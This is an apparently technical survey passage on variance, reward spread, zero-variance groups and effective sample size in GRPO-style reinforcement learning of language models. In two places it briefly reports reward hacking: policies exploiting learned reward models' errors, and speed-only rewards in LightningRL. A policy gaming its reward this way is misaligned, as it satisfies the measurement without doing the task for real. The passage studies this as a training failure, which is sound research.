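After one epoch of RLOO, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the true gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 on the dataset's. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the true gain, at 0.94. These coefficients come from only six reward models, one of them built to have low variance. In the four analyses with a 1-billion-parameter policy, reward variance correlated with the true gain at only 0.26 to 0.41.

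Training progressed much more slowly on the flattened reward than on the less accurate models. This fits the theorem, but flattening leaves half of the prompts with almost no effect on training, so the result is weak evidence about reward models that someone would use in practice. More surprisingly, training on one of the learned models, without any flattening, raised the true reward more in the first couple of epochs than training on the true reward did. All five learned models had a higher variance than the true reward.

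This advantage was temporary because the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors (*reward hacking*). With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. The more accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with less drift from the initial policy. These results therefore support using a high-variance, less accurate reward model only for short training runs.

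A second set of experiments used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The reward model that gave the largest true gain varied with the policy, although some differences were within the error bars. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers. With a finetuned Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, it produced the largest gain in the training reward, 0.90, but a true gain of only 0.27. RM-Tulu-V2-8B produced a training reward gain of 0.74 and a true gain of 0.32.

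Multiplying all rewards by a constant greater than 1 would raise their variance, but it would also multiply the sampling noise in the gradient by that constant. In the researchers' preliminary experiments, this scaling did not change the trends.

### What GRPO's division does to near-ties

GRPO rescales each group by its own standard deviation. In the four-answer example, this gives the wide and narrow models the same advantages: 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. This removes the narrow model's disadvantage, which is useful when its small score differences are real.

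Suppose that four answers to another prompt are equally good, but a reward model's errors give them scores of 0.504, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.496. GRPO's advantages are again 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Without division by the standard deviation, the largest would be 0.004, compared with 0.4 for the wide model's group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. The answer with the higher score gets 1 and the other gets −1, however close the scores are.

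The division scales a group's signal and noise equally, so it doesn't by itself make that group's update less reliable. It does harm by changing the group's weight in the batch. The group of equally good answers would otherwise have advantages a hundredth the size of the wide model's, but the division makes random preferences among those answers count as much as real differences in quality.

Right-or-wrong rewards limit this effect because they can't produce a near-tie in a small group. In a group of eight, the largest standard deviation is only 1.51 times the smallest nonzero one, so dividing by it can't amplify one group's rewards over another's by more than that factor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with training a recommender, where the reward for an item is the share of people who named it. If one list in a group contains an item that one person in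 40 named and the other lists score zero, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. One training run with this reward diverged, but another that used a different model and a length control did not. The paper therefore treats the fortyfold amplification as a worst case.

Wang, Gui and colleagues derived a general limit for rewards that contain random noise. For a group of $G$ answers, the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient estimate is at most

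$$\sqrt{G} \cdot \frac{\text{reward spread}}{\text{standard deviation of the reward noise}}.$$

Noise here means randomness in the score of a fixed answer, as when a judge gives the same answer a different verdict on a second run. A reward model that gives an answer the same wrong score every time has no noise in this sense, so the bound sets no limit.

Errors can also reverse the direction in which training pushes an answer. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyzes this for independent, normally distributed judge errors. Take an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation above the average of a large group. If the errors have the same standard deviation as the true rewards, the answer's advantage has the right sign about 84% of the time. If the errors' standard deviation is ten times as large, this falls to about 54%.

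Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested dropping the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model. Without the division, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of another benchmark, it rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. With a reward that also favored diverse answers, dropping the division helped on AlpacaEval and made little difference to creative writing. It also had little effect on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. These results agree with the noise explanation, but the team trained only one model per method.

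Dropping the division isn't always best. In the recommender experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, dividing by each group's standard deviation gave better results than using one scale for the whole batch.

### Partial credit and rubrics

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt, for example that a medical answer names a drug's main side effect. A judge, usually another language model, checks each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned. With $m$ equally weighted criteria, the reward can take $m+1$ values instead of two, so ties should be less common. Short rubrics add few possible scores, which is why *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) removed prompts with fewer than four criteria.

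Graded rewards still produce many ties. In *ARBOR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions by searching the web. Their base reward gave partial credit for words shared with the reference answer, yet in 41% to 48% of groups every answer received the same reward. In nearly all of these groups, either every answer was fully correct or every answer earned nothing. Only about 3% of all groups had the same partial score for every answer.

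The team then added a small rubric score for the quality of the search. A judge model compared pairs of rollouts on general criteria, such as whether the policy stopped searching once it had enough evidence. The added score reduced the share of zero-variance groups:

| Model | Base reward only | With rubric score | Accuracy gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 4.0 points |
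| Qwen3-8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 2.0 points |

Adding a small score can also create near-ties. The rubric score had a weight of 0.1, but if the base rewards in a group are all equal, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels that weight, and the rubric scores alone determine the advantages. ARBOR reduces this risk by discarding a rubric's scores when they barely vary within a group and by dropping rubrics whose scores stop agreeing with correctness.

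*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracked the spread of rubric scores during training. Advantages were zero in 24.5% of groups, and this share did not grow over 700 steps. But the average spread, initially 0.073, shrank steadily as scores approached the top of the scale. Counting only exact ties would miss this narrowing, which makes any errors by the judge larger relative to the remaining score differences.

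Adding up points can also hide differences between answers. Two answers that each meet three of five criteria get the same reward, even if they don't meet the same three. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead use a statistical model from educational testing to estimate the overall quality that best explains which criteria an answer met. The model accounts for how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. In a comparison that varied only difficulty, the model separated 83.3% of the tied pairs on medical prompts and 39.3% on science prompts.

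Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria when trained with this reward than when trained with summed points, in one run per method. It is less clear that the new distinctions were correct. Yazdani and colleagues hid one criterion and used the verdicts on the others to predict which answers met it. Their method ranked the answers no better than a plain average of those verdicts.

Combining a coarse reward with a fine one can also produce near-ties. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that generates several tokens at once, rewarding both correctness and speed. When they added the two rewards before normalizing, correctness dominated and many answers ended up nearly tied. Normalizing each reward separately within the group before adding them produced fewer near-ties and steadier training. They also discarded groups whose answers were all about equally fast,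 because nearly identical rewards give the policy little to learn from. They discarded groups with no correct answer too, because speed alone would then decide the reward, which often led to reward hacking.

A wider spread does not guarantee better training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tested rubrics that were written separately for each question and kept fixed during training. Compared with GRPO on the base reward, these rubrics raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.3 points, left the 8-billion model's unchanged and lowered the 14-billion model's by 4.1 points.

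## Counting the samples that contribute to an update

The effective sample size of a batch depends on how many of its groups contain both right and wrong answers, which is related to reward sparsity but distinct from it. If the policy solves a prompt 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight are all correct and produce no update, even though rewards are plentiful. A group with only one success in 64 rollouts has very sparse rewards but still produces an update.

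### The probability of a zero-variance group

Suppose that rewards are 1 or 0 and that the policy generates the $G$ rollouts independently. Each is correct with probability $p$, so all of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all of them are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. A group can't be both, so the two probabilities add up:

$$\Pr(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

| Rollouts per group | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
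|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 81.5% | 65.6% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 92.3% | 66.3% | 43.0% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 44.0% | 18.5% | 0.003% |
| 64 | 52.6% | 3.8% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the formula unchanged, so the column for 0.05 also applies to a pass rate of 0.95.

Now take a batch of 512 prompts with eight rollouts each, in which a quarter of the prompts have each of four pass rates.

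| Pass rate | Prompts | Chance that a group is informative | Expected informative groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 128 | 7.7% | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 128 | 57.0% | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 99.2% | 127.0 |
| 0.95 | 128 | 33.7% | 43.1 |
| All | 512 | 49.4% | 252.9 |

About 253 groups are informative, varying by about eight from one step to the next. The other 259 groups use about half of the 4,096 rollouts, and a third of these groups are all correct. The average reward in this batch is 0.39, which is not sparse. The formula has to be applied to each prompt's pass rate and the results averaged. Applying it to the average reward instead would predict 502 informative groups, almost twice the true number.

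The waste matters because generation takes up much of each training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 49% of the average step on one workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. Earlier measurements cited in the paper range from about 70% to over 90%.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. The published data include how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts. They estimated that 59% of groups would have zero variance at a group size of four, 44% at eight, 32% at 16 and 17% at 64.

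These estimates are somewhat too high because they treat each recorded solve rate as the exact pass rate. Bay and Yearick avoided this error by also drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts, and got 43% for groups of eight and 30% for groups of 16. The error is larger for big groups. The formula gives 17% for groups of 64, but Llama's 64 attempts were all right or all wrong on only 11.2% of the problems (7.2% always solved, 4.0% never). Bay and Yearick conclude that these problems would give no signal at any group size, but that is too strong, since a problem with a 1% pass rate has a 53% chance of 64 failures in a row.

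The 44% figure describes one untrained model on one dataset, and training changes it. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts that started with Big-Math's pass rates, each with its own one-parameter policy. The share of zero-variance groups rose toward 100% as the policies learned to solve their prompts. It matched the formula almost exactly, as expected, because the simulation satisfies the formula's assumptions by construction.

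### Three quantities called effective sample size

The simplest measure of effective sample size is the number of informative groups, which is 253 in the example. It is appropriate when rollouts are fresh and advantages are computed within each group. It treats all informative groups as equally useful.

A second version handles samples with unequal weights. For weights $w_i$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

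Kish's formula for effective sample size, which *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) traces to the statistician Kish's work of 1965, comes from comparing two averages. If independent samples each have variance $v$, their weighted average has variance $v\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $n$ such samples has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives $n = (\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. Eight samples with equal weights count as eight, but if one has a weight of 5 and the other seven have a weight of 1, they count as $144/32 = 4.5$. With a weight of 1 for every informative group and 0 for the rest, the formula gives the number of informative groups. It assumes that the samples are equally noisy and that the weights are unrelated to the noise.

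The third version puts *importance weights* into Kish's formula. Training systems often reuse rollouts from an earlier version of the policy, or keep generating rollouts while the optimizer updates the policy. To correct for this, they weight each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. The resulting effective sample size is then divided by the number of rollouts. *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that this fraction is exactly 1 for fresh rollouts and that a small value means a noisy gradient estimate.

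In a large batch, the effective sample size as a fraction of the batch approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$, where $\chi^2$ is the variance of the importance weights. For the same average drift between the policies, this fraction is lower when a few tokens with large ratios account for most of the drift, according to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an upper limit of $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ on the fraction, where KL is the divergence between the two policies over whole answers. Divergence adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.001 per token comes to 1 over 1,000 tokens, which limits the effective sample size to 37% of the batch.

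Importance weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* used the records of 44,894 stroke patients to evaluate a treatment policy that differed from what their doctors had done. After weighting, the effective sample size was about 94.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a fall in effective sample size is a warning sign of failed training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with rollouts up to ten updates old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, the policy moved abruptly away from the one generating the rollouts, and reward and accuracy dropped. To prevent this, they multiply the learning rate by the square root of the effective sample size relative to its value for fresh rollouts, so a fall to a quarter halves the learning rate. With this rule and a new baseline, a tool-using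 model matched the best accuracy of fully synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Overlapping generation with training saved the time, and the two changes kept training stable.

The same formula can help check whether old rollouts still give a usable estimate of a prompt's pass rate. *DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) accepts such an estimate only if eight stored rollouts have an effective sample size of at least 3. In the paper's test, 88.7% of prompts met this threshold, and the overall error was lower than with thresholds of 1, 2, 4 or 5.

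Importance weights do not depend on rewards, so if all 4,096 fresh rollouts in a batch are wrong, the third version gives 4,096 and the first gives 0. In a batch of stale rollouts, every group can be informative while a single rollout dominates the update. A system that reuses rollouts therefore needs to track both quantities.

### Why lopsided groups count for less

The simple count treats a group with one success in eight like an evenly split group. A calculation in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) makes it possible to compare them. Write each rollout's score vector as an average plus a random deviation $v_i$. The average is $m_+$ for correct rollouts and $m_-$ for wrong ones. Assume that the deviations are independent, average to zero and have the same mean squared length $\tau^2$ whether the rollout is correct or wrong. GRPO's update from one group is then

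$$g = \sigma\,(m_+ - m_-) + \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i v_i.$$

The first term is the signal and the second is noise. Because the deviations are independent, the expected squared length of the noise is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{G^2}\sum_i A_i^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{G}.$$

The last step holds because GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the squared advantages of every informative group add up to $G$. Every informative group therefore adds the same amount of noise, while its signal grows in proportion to $\sigma$. The ratio of squared signal to noise is

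$$\frac{G\,\sigma^2\,\|m_+ - m_-\|^2}{\tau^2}.$$

For an evenly split group $\sigma^2$ is 1/4, so another group of the same size is worth $4\sigma^2$ times as much.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Worth relative to an even split |
|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 44% |
| 2 or 6 | 75% |
| 3 or 5 | 94% |
| 4 | 100% |

Kish's formula gives the same values if the weights are the absolute advantages. The signed advantages can't be used because they sum to zero. With one success in eight rollouts, the successful rollout has a weight of 2.65 and the other seven each have a weight of 0.38. The effective sample size is then 3.5 rollouts, which is 44% of eight.

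Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division, which makes both signal and noise smaller by the factor $\sigma$. Each group's signal-to-noise ratio stays the same, but a lopsided group adds less noise to the batch. If $m_+ - m_-$ and $\tau$ are also the same for all prompts, the 253 informative groups in the example are equivalent to about 178 evenly split groups under Dr. GRPO and about 173 under GRPO.

This discount depends on the assumption about noise, which can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of an answer that needs 100 independent steps, all correct answers take the same steps, so their score vectors are identical and have no noise. In this example, a group with one success in eight at a pass rate of 1% has a signal-to-noise ratio about six times that of an evenly split group at 50%. The factor $4\sigma^2$ is more reliable for comparing groups from similar prompts than for comparing easy prompts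 with hard ones.

### More prompts or more rollouts per prompt

With a budget of 4,096 rollouts, a trainer can sample 512 prompts eight times each or 64 prompts 64 times each. Larger groups are less likely to have zero reward variance, but the batch contains fewer of them. The table gives the expected number of informative groups when all prompts have the same pass rate.

| Prompts × rollouts | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
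|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 4 | 40 | 352 | 896 |
| 512 × 8 | 40 | 292 | 508 |
| 256 × 16 | 38 | 209 | 256 |
| 64 × 64 | 30 | 64 | 64 |

Judged by the count alone, the smallest groups always win. But a large informative group contains more rollouts, so its update is less noisy. Under the same noise assumptions and Dr. GRPO's weighting, $N$ rollouts are worth

$$N \cdot 4p(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

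rollouts from evenly split groups. Going from groups of eight to groups of 64 raises the last factor from 0.875 to 0.984, a gain of 12.5% at any pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the 4,096 rollouts are worth 142 in groups of eight and 160 in groups of 64. On this account, larger groups do little to make up for a low pass rate when the total budget is fixed.

Sampling more prompts has another advantage, because different prompts pull the parameters in different directions and a small selection may be unrepresentative. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyzed GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. For $B$ prompts with $G$ rollouts each, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is roughly

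$$\frac{a}{B} + \frac{b}{BG} + \frac{c}{BG^2}.$$

Here $a$ measures how much the gradient varies between prompts. The second term is the sampling noise that would remain if the baseline were the policy's exact expected reward. The third is the error added by estimating the baseline from the group. With a fixed budget $N = BG$, the sum becomes $aG/N + b/N + c/(NG)$. Larger groups increase the first term and reduce the last, so the best group size is about $\sqrt{c/a}$, regardless of the budget.

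Zhou, Ye and colleagues extend this result from a single gradient estimate to the quality of the final policy, and they report experiments in which the best group size did not depend on the training budget. The extension assumes that a policy with a small gradient is already close to optimal. This assumption is less plausible when rewards are sparse, because a policy that almost never succeeds has a tiny gradient but is far from optimal.

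*Prism-GRPO* (2026) tested a method for learning from groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. It trained robot-control policies with 512 rollouts per update, in groups of 8, 16 or 32. The method helped most with groups of 8 and made almost no difference with groups of 32, as one would expect if larger groups are less likely to have all rollouts succeed or all fail.

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) kept the number of groups per update at 32 instead, so larger groups meant more data. Raising the group size from 4 to 16 increased a small model's single-attempt accuracy from 46.5% to 46.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts from 73.2% to 75.1%. These gains are modest for four times as many rollouts per update, and they come from one random seed. A trainer could also give hard prompts more rollouts than easy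 ones, as *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes, but this requires some idea of a prompt's difficulty in advance.

### The group-size law

Bay and Yearick approach the choice of group size differently. In a finite group, the average of $\sigma$ takes the place of the factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in GRPO's large-group update, and it is smaller. The reason is that $\sigma$, as a function of the share of correct answers, is a curve that bends downward. Random variation in that share therefore lowers the average. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

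$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{8Gp(1-p)}.$$

To keep the shortfall below a fraction $e$, the group size must be at least about

$$G \approx \frac{1}{8\,e\,p(1-p)}.$$

The table lists the exact group sizes, with the approximation in parentheses.

| Pass rate | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 (5) | 11 (10) | 51 (50) |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 (6) | 14 (12) | 61 (60) |
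| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 (14) | 36 (28) | 144 (139) |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 (26) | 69 (53) | 273 (263) |

The approximation fails near pass rates of 0 and 1. It assumes that the share of correct answers in each group stays close to $p$, but when successes are rare, most small groups contain none. With eight rollouts at a pass rate of 5%, the expected update is 54% of its large-group value, while the approximation gives 67%. At a pass rate of 1%, the true figure is 26% and the approximation gives −58%, which is impossible. At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, the update is zero for any group size.

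Bay and Yearick infer that a single group size allocates too many rollouts to medium prompts and too few to hard ones. But the law describes a side effect of GRPO's division. Without the division, the expected update is $p(1-p)(1-1/G)\,(m_+ - m_-)$. With 20 rollouts, this is 95% of its large-group value for every pass rate strictly between 0 and 1, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. A GRPO user can use the law to calculate how much small groups reduce the weight of hard prompts compared with large groups. The law does not establish that 69 rollouts on one hard prompt improve the policy more than the same rollouts spread over several.

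### What larger groups did in training

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on this choice in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute as the total number of rollouts, which is prompts per batch times rollouts per prompt times the number of updates. In the main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The model initially solved the easy problems 30% to 60% of the time and the hard ones at most once in 16 attempts.

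On both the easy and hard problem sets, the best number of rollouts per prompt rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. Runs with small groups improved quickly at first but plateaued early. With 32 prompts per batch, groups of 512 rollouts were best on the easy problems at the highest budgets, and groups of 2,048 did no better. On the hard problems, the best group size leveled off sooner, and groups of 512 gave lower final performance than smaller ones.

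This is the opposite of what we would expect from the group-size law. Cheng and colleagues explain that with very large groups, most rollouts go to problems the model still can't solve. Smaller groups allow more updates for the same compute, and those updates improve the problems on which the model already has some success. The comparison between the two sets is imperfect because the runs on easy problems used a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, while the runs on hard problems used neither, and the largest batches were four times as big on the easy problems as on the hard ones.

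On easy problems, larger groups mainly raised the share that the model solved in all four of four attempts, while on hard problems they mainly raised the share that it solved at least once in four. On problems that the original model had failed 128 times in a row, larger groups still increased the number solved at least once, but they made the model less consistent and lowered the average reward. The best group size therefore depends on whether the goal is to solve new problems or to solve familiar ones reliably.

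At a fixed batch size, the best split on easy problems used many prompts when few updates were planned, and more rollouts per prompt (a larger group size) as the number of updates grew. On hard problems the best split shifted back and forth without a simple pattern. Changing the number of prompts on easy problems moved the validation reward over a range of 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for changing the group size. On hard problems the ranges were 2.2% and 3.1%. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size first, using the fewest prompts that keep training stable, and spending the remaining compute on more updates.

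These results conflict with the theoretical finding of Zhou, Ye and colleagues that the best group size is the same for every budget. One likely reason is interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. Even on the easy set, pass rates fell to near zero on some problems the model could initially solve. At equal compute, groups of 128 left fewer such problems than groups of eight. The amount of training data also mattered. With 6,000 easy problems, performance kept improving up to groups of 512, but with only 500 it peaked at 256, and larger groups led to overfitting.

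## Measuring reward spread and pass rates in practice

GRPO already computes the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so counting the informative groups in a batch is easy. Pass rates are harder to measure, because eight answers give only a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate, and that rate changes as the policy learns.

### What to log during a run

Average reward can hide a lack of reward spread within groups. Suppose two batches each contain 100 groups of eight answers, and half the answers in each batch are correct. In the mixed batch, 50 groups have four correct answers, 25 have two and 25 have six. In the split batch, 45 groups are all correct, 45 are all wrong and 10 have four correct answers.

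| | Mixed batch | Split batch |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Informative groups | 100 | 10 |
| Mean within-group standard deviation | 0.467 | 0.050 |
| Variance within groups | 0.219 | 0.025 |
| Variance between groups | 0.031 | 0.225 |

The standard deviation of all the rewards in a batch would not reveal the problem either. For right-or-wrong rewards, the average reward determines the total variance in the batch, which is 0.25 in both cases. Only the variance within groups produces an update, because the group baseline removes differences between groups.

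The most useful single number is the share of informative groups, which *LEEPS* (2026) calls the *non-trivial ratio*. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends logging the share of the remaining groups, those with zero reward variance, from the first step because other metrics can look healthy after learning has stopped. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), which used groups of 16, the zero-variance share stayed below 35% in stable runs. In runs that collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. These thresholds may not apply elsewhere, because the runs also trained models to reason more briefly.

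All-correct and all-wrong groups should be counted separately because they have opposite causes. In a sparse-reward experiment from *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups were all wrong at the start, and this share fell as the policy improved. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of zero-variance groups rose because the policies had mastered their prompts. A combined count could stay flat while one kind of group replaced the other.

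A histogram of correct answers per group shows whether the informative groups are lopsided or evenly split. It exaggerates how much pass rates differ between prompts, because sampling noise spreads out the counts. If every prompt had a pass rate of 50%, only 27% of groups of eight would have exactly four correct answers.

The mean within-group standard deviation is the average factor in GRPO's update, but it depends on the group size. To compare runs with different group sizes, one can average the within-group variance and multiply it by $G/(G-1)$, which gives an unbiased estimate of the average $p(1-p)$.

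The number of informative groups per million generated tokens measures how efficiently a run produces them. The 512-prompt batch in the previous section had about 253 informative groups. If its answers average 1,000 tokens, it yields 62 informative groups per million tokens. If they average 4,000 tokens, it yields only 15, although the share of informative groups is the same. The token count should include tokens from any groups that the trainer discards.

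### Zero-variance groups in real runs

Published figures vary widely between tasks and setups.

| Task | Setup | Stage of training | Zero-variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH problems, groups of 8 | Early | 53.6% |
| Mathematics | Same run | Middle | 61.0% |
| Mathematics | Same run | Late | 61.8% |
| Code | HumanEval+ problems | Worst point | 85% |
| Tool calling, one turn | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Whole run | About 80% |
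| Tool calling, several turns | Qwen3-4B | Whole run | About 80% |

The mathematics figures come from *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose main experiments train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In 9,922 of 16,882 logged steps, all the answers in the group had the same reward, and those answers took up more than 46 million tokens. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same dataset, also with eight answers per group, and likewise found that a growing share of problems gave no gradient late in training.

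Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report the tool-calling figures in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*. They filtered out very easy and very hard single-turn prompts before training, but this one-time filter did not prevent the waste.

The code figure comes from *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) and appears to be calculated from the policy's average pass rate, not from a count of groups. As with the 512-prompt batch, this method can only understate the share of groups with zero variance, so the true share was at least 85% if the answers were independent. The paper also derives the pass rate below which most groups have zero variance, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight and 4.2% for groups of 16.

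These shares are not directly comparable, since larger groups produce fewer ties and each team chose its own prompts.

### Estimating a pass rate from a few answers

If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the estimate $k/G$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}}.$$

If a prompt's true pass rate is $p$ and $k$ of $G$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate $k/G$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/G}$. With eight answers, this is 0.18 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.11 at 10%. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. Since $p$ is unknown, people usually substitute $k/G$ for it in the formula, but this wrongly gives an error of zero when the answers are all correct or all incorrect, as with 0 of 8.

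A better method is to find the largest pass rate that is still plausible. A policy with pass rate $p$ fails all eight attempts with probability $(1-p)^8$. Setting this to 2.5% gives $p = 0.37$, so the 95% interval for 0 correct answers out of 8 is 0 to 37%. When a prompt's group has no correct answers, the policy could be unable to solve it or could solve it a third of the time.

| Attempts, none correct | Upper end of the 95% interval | Jeffreys estimate |
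|---|---|---|
| 8 | 37% | 5.6% |
| 32 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 128 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 512 | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Some prompts stay uninformative even with very large samples. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts.

A perfect score is an equally uncertain estimate of the pass rate. Kong and colleagues describe a problem on which the model scored 8 of 8 the last time it came up in training, but only 69% over 32 attempts. At that pass rate, a group of eight is all correct 5% of the time. The problem took 25 groups to reach a perfect score, and if the pass rate had been 69% throughout, the chance of at least one perfect group in 25 would have been about 72%.

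The Jeffreys estimate in the table is a *shrinkage estimate*, which moves the raw result toward a value expected in advance. It adds half a success and half a failure:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k + 1/2}{G + 1}.$$

The Jeffreys estimate is never exactly 0 or 1, but it pulls everything toward 50%, which is the wrong direction if most prompts are very hard. An alternative is to use the distribution of pass rates in the training set as the prior. If that is a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8, which has a mean of 10%, the estimate is $(k+0.2)/(G+2)$. For one correct answer in eight, this gives 12%, while the Jeffreys estimate is 17%.

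Selecting prompts by a noisy estimate creates a further error. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a pass rate of 10%, and a trainer samples eight answers to each. About 38 prompts will have three or more correct answers, with an average score of 39%. If the trainer selects these as prompts of medium difficulty, their next groups of eight will average about 10% again, an effect called *regression to the mean*. The fall is smaller when the prompts' pass rates really differ, but it rarely disappears. Prompts chosen because they scored 0 of 8 will likewise seem to improve without any training. To measure progress on selected prompts, a researcher needs fresh answers from the initial policy, sampled after the selection.

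### How pass rates drift

Every update can change the pass rates, so estimates from old answers can be outdated, but estimates from only a few new answers are noisy. Kong and colleagues found that the pass rates of individual problems fluctuated considerably during training, despite an overall upward trend. Much of this fluctuation could be sampling noise. Even if a prompt's true pass rate stays at 50%, the difference between the pass rates measured on two successive groups of eight answers has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

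Kong and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging over a problem's history, but the average lags behind the policy. If a pass rate rises steadily from 10% to 60%, the average over the whole period is 35%.

Easy prompts tend to stay easy. Liu, Qian and colleagues found that, for most of training, a prompt whose answers were all correct in one pass through the data had more than an 80% chance of having them all correct again in the next pass. For multi-turn tasks, the chance was over 90%.

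### Temperature, length limits and verifier errors

A pass rate depends on the sampling *temperature*, which controls how often the policy picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero, the policy always picks the most likely token, so all answers to a prompt are the same and every group has zero reward variance. Higher temperatures make answers more varied, but also make mistakes more likely. Pass rates meant to guide training should therefore be measured at the training temperature. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the temperature for prompts that have stopped producing informative groups.

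Length limits can have a large effect on pass rates. Yu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on the 2024 AIME with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Only 13.5% of its attempts contained a final answer in the required format, and all of those answers were correct, so its score of 13.5% measured how often it finished within the limit. In training, such a limit creates reward spread between short and long answers, even when the long ones would have been correct.

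Verifier errors create false spread too. Suppose a verifier rejects a correct answer with probability $a$ and accepts a wrong one with probability $b$, whatever the answer looks like. The observed pass rate is then

$$q = b + (1-a-b)\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla_\theta\, q = (1-a-b)\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

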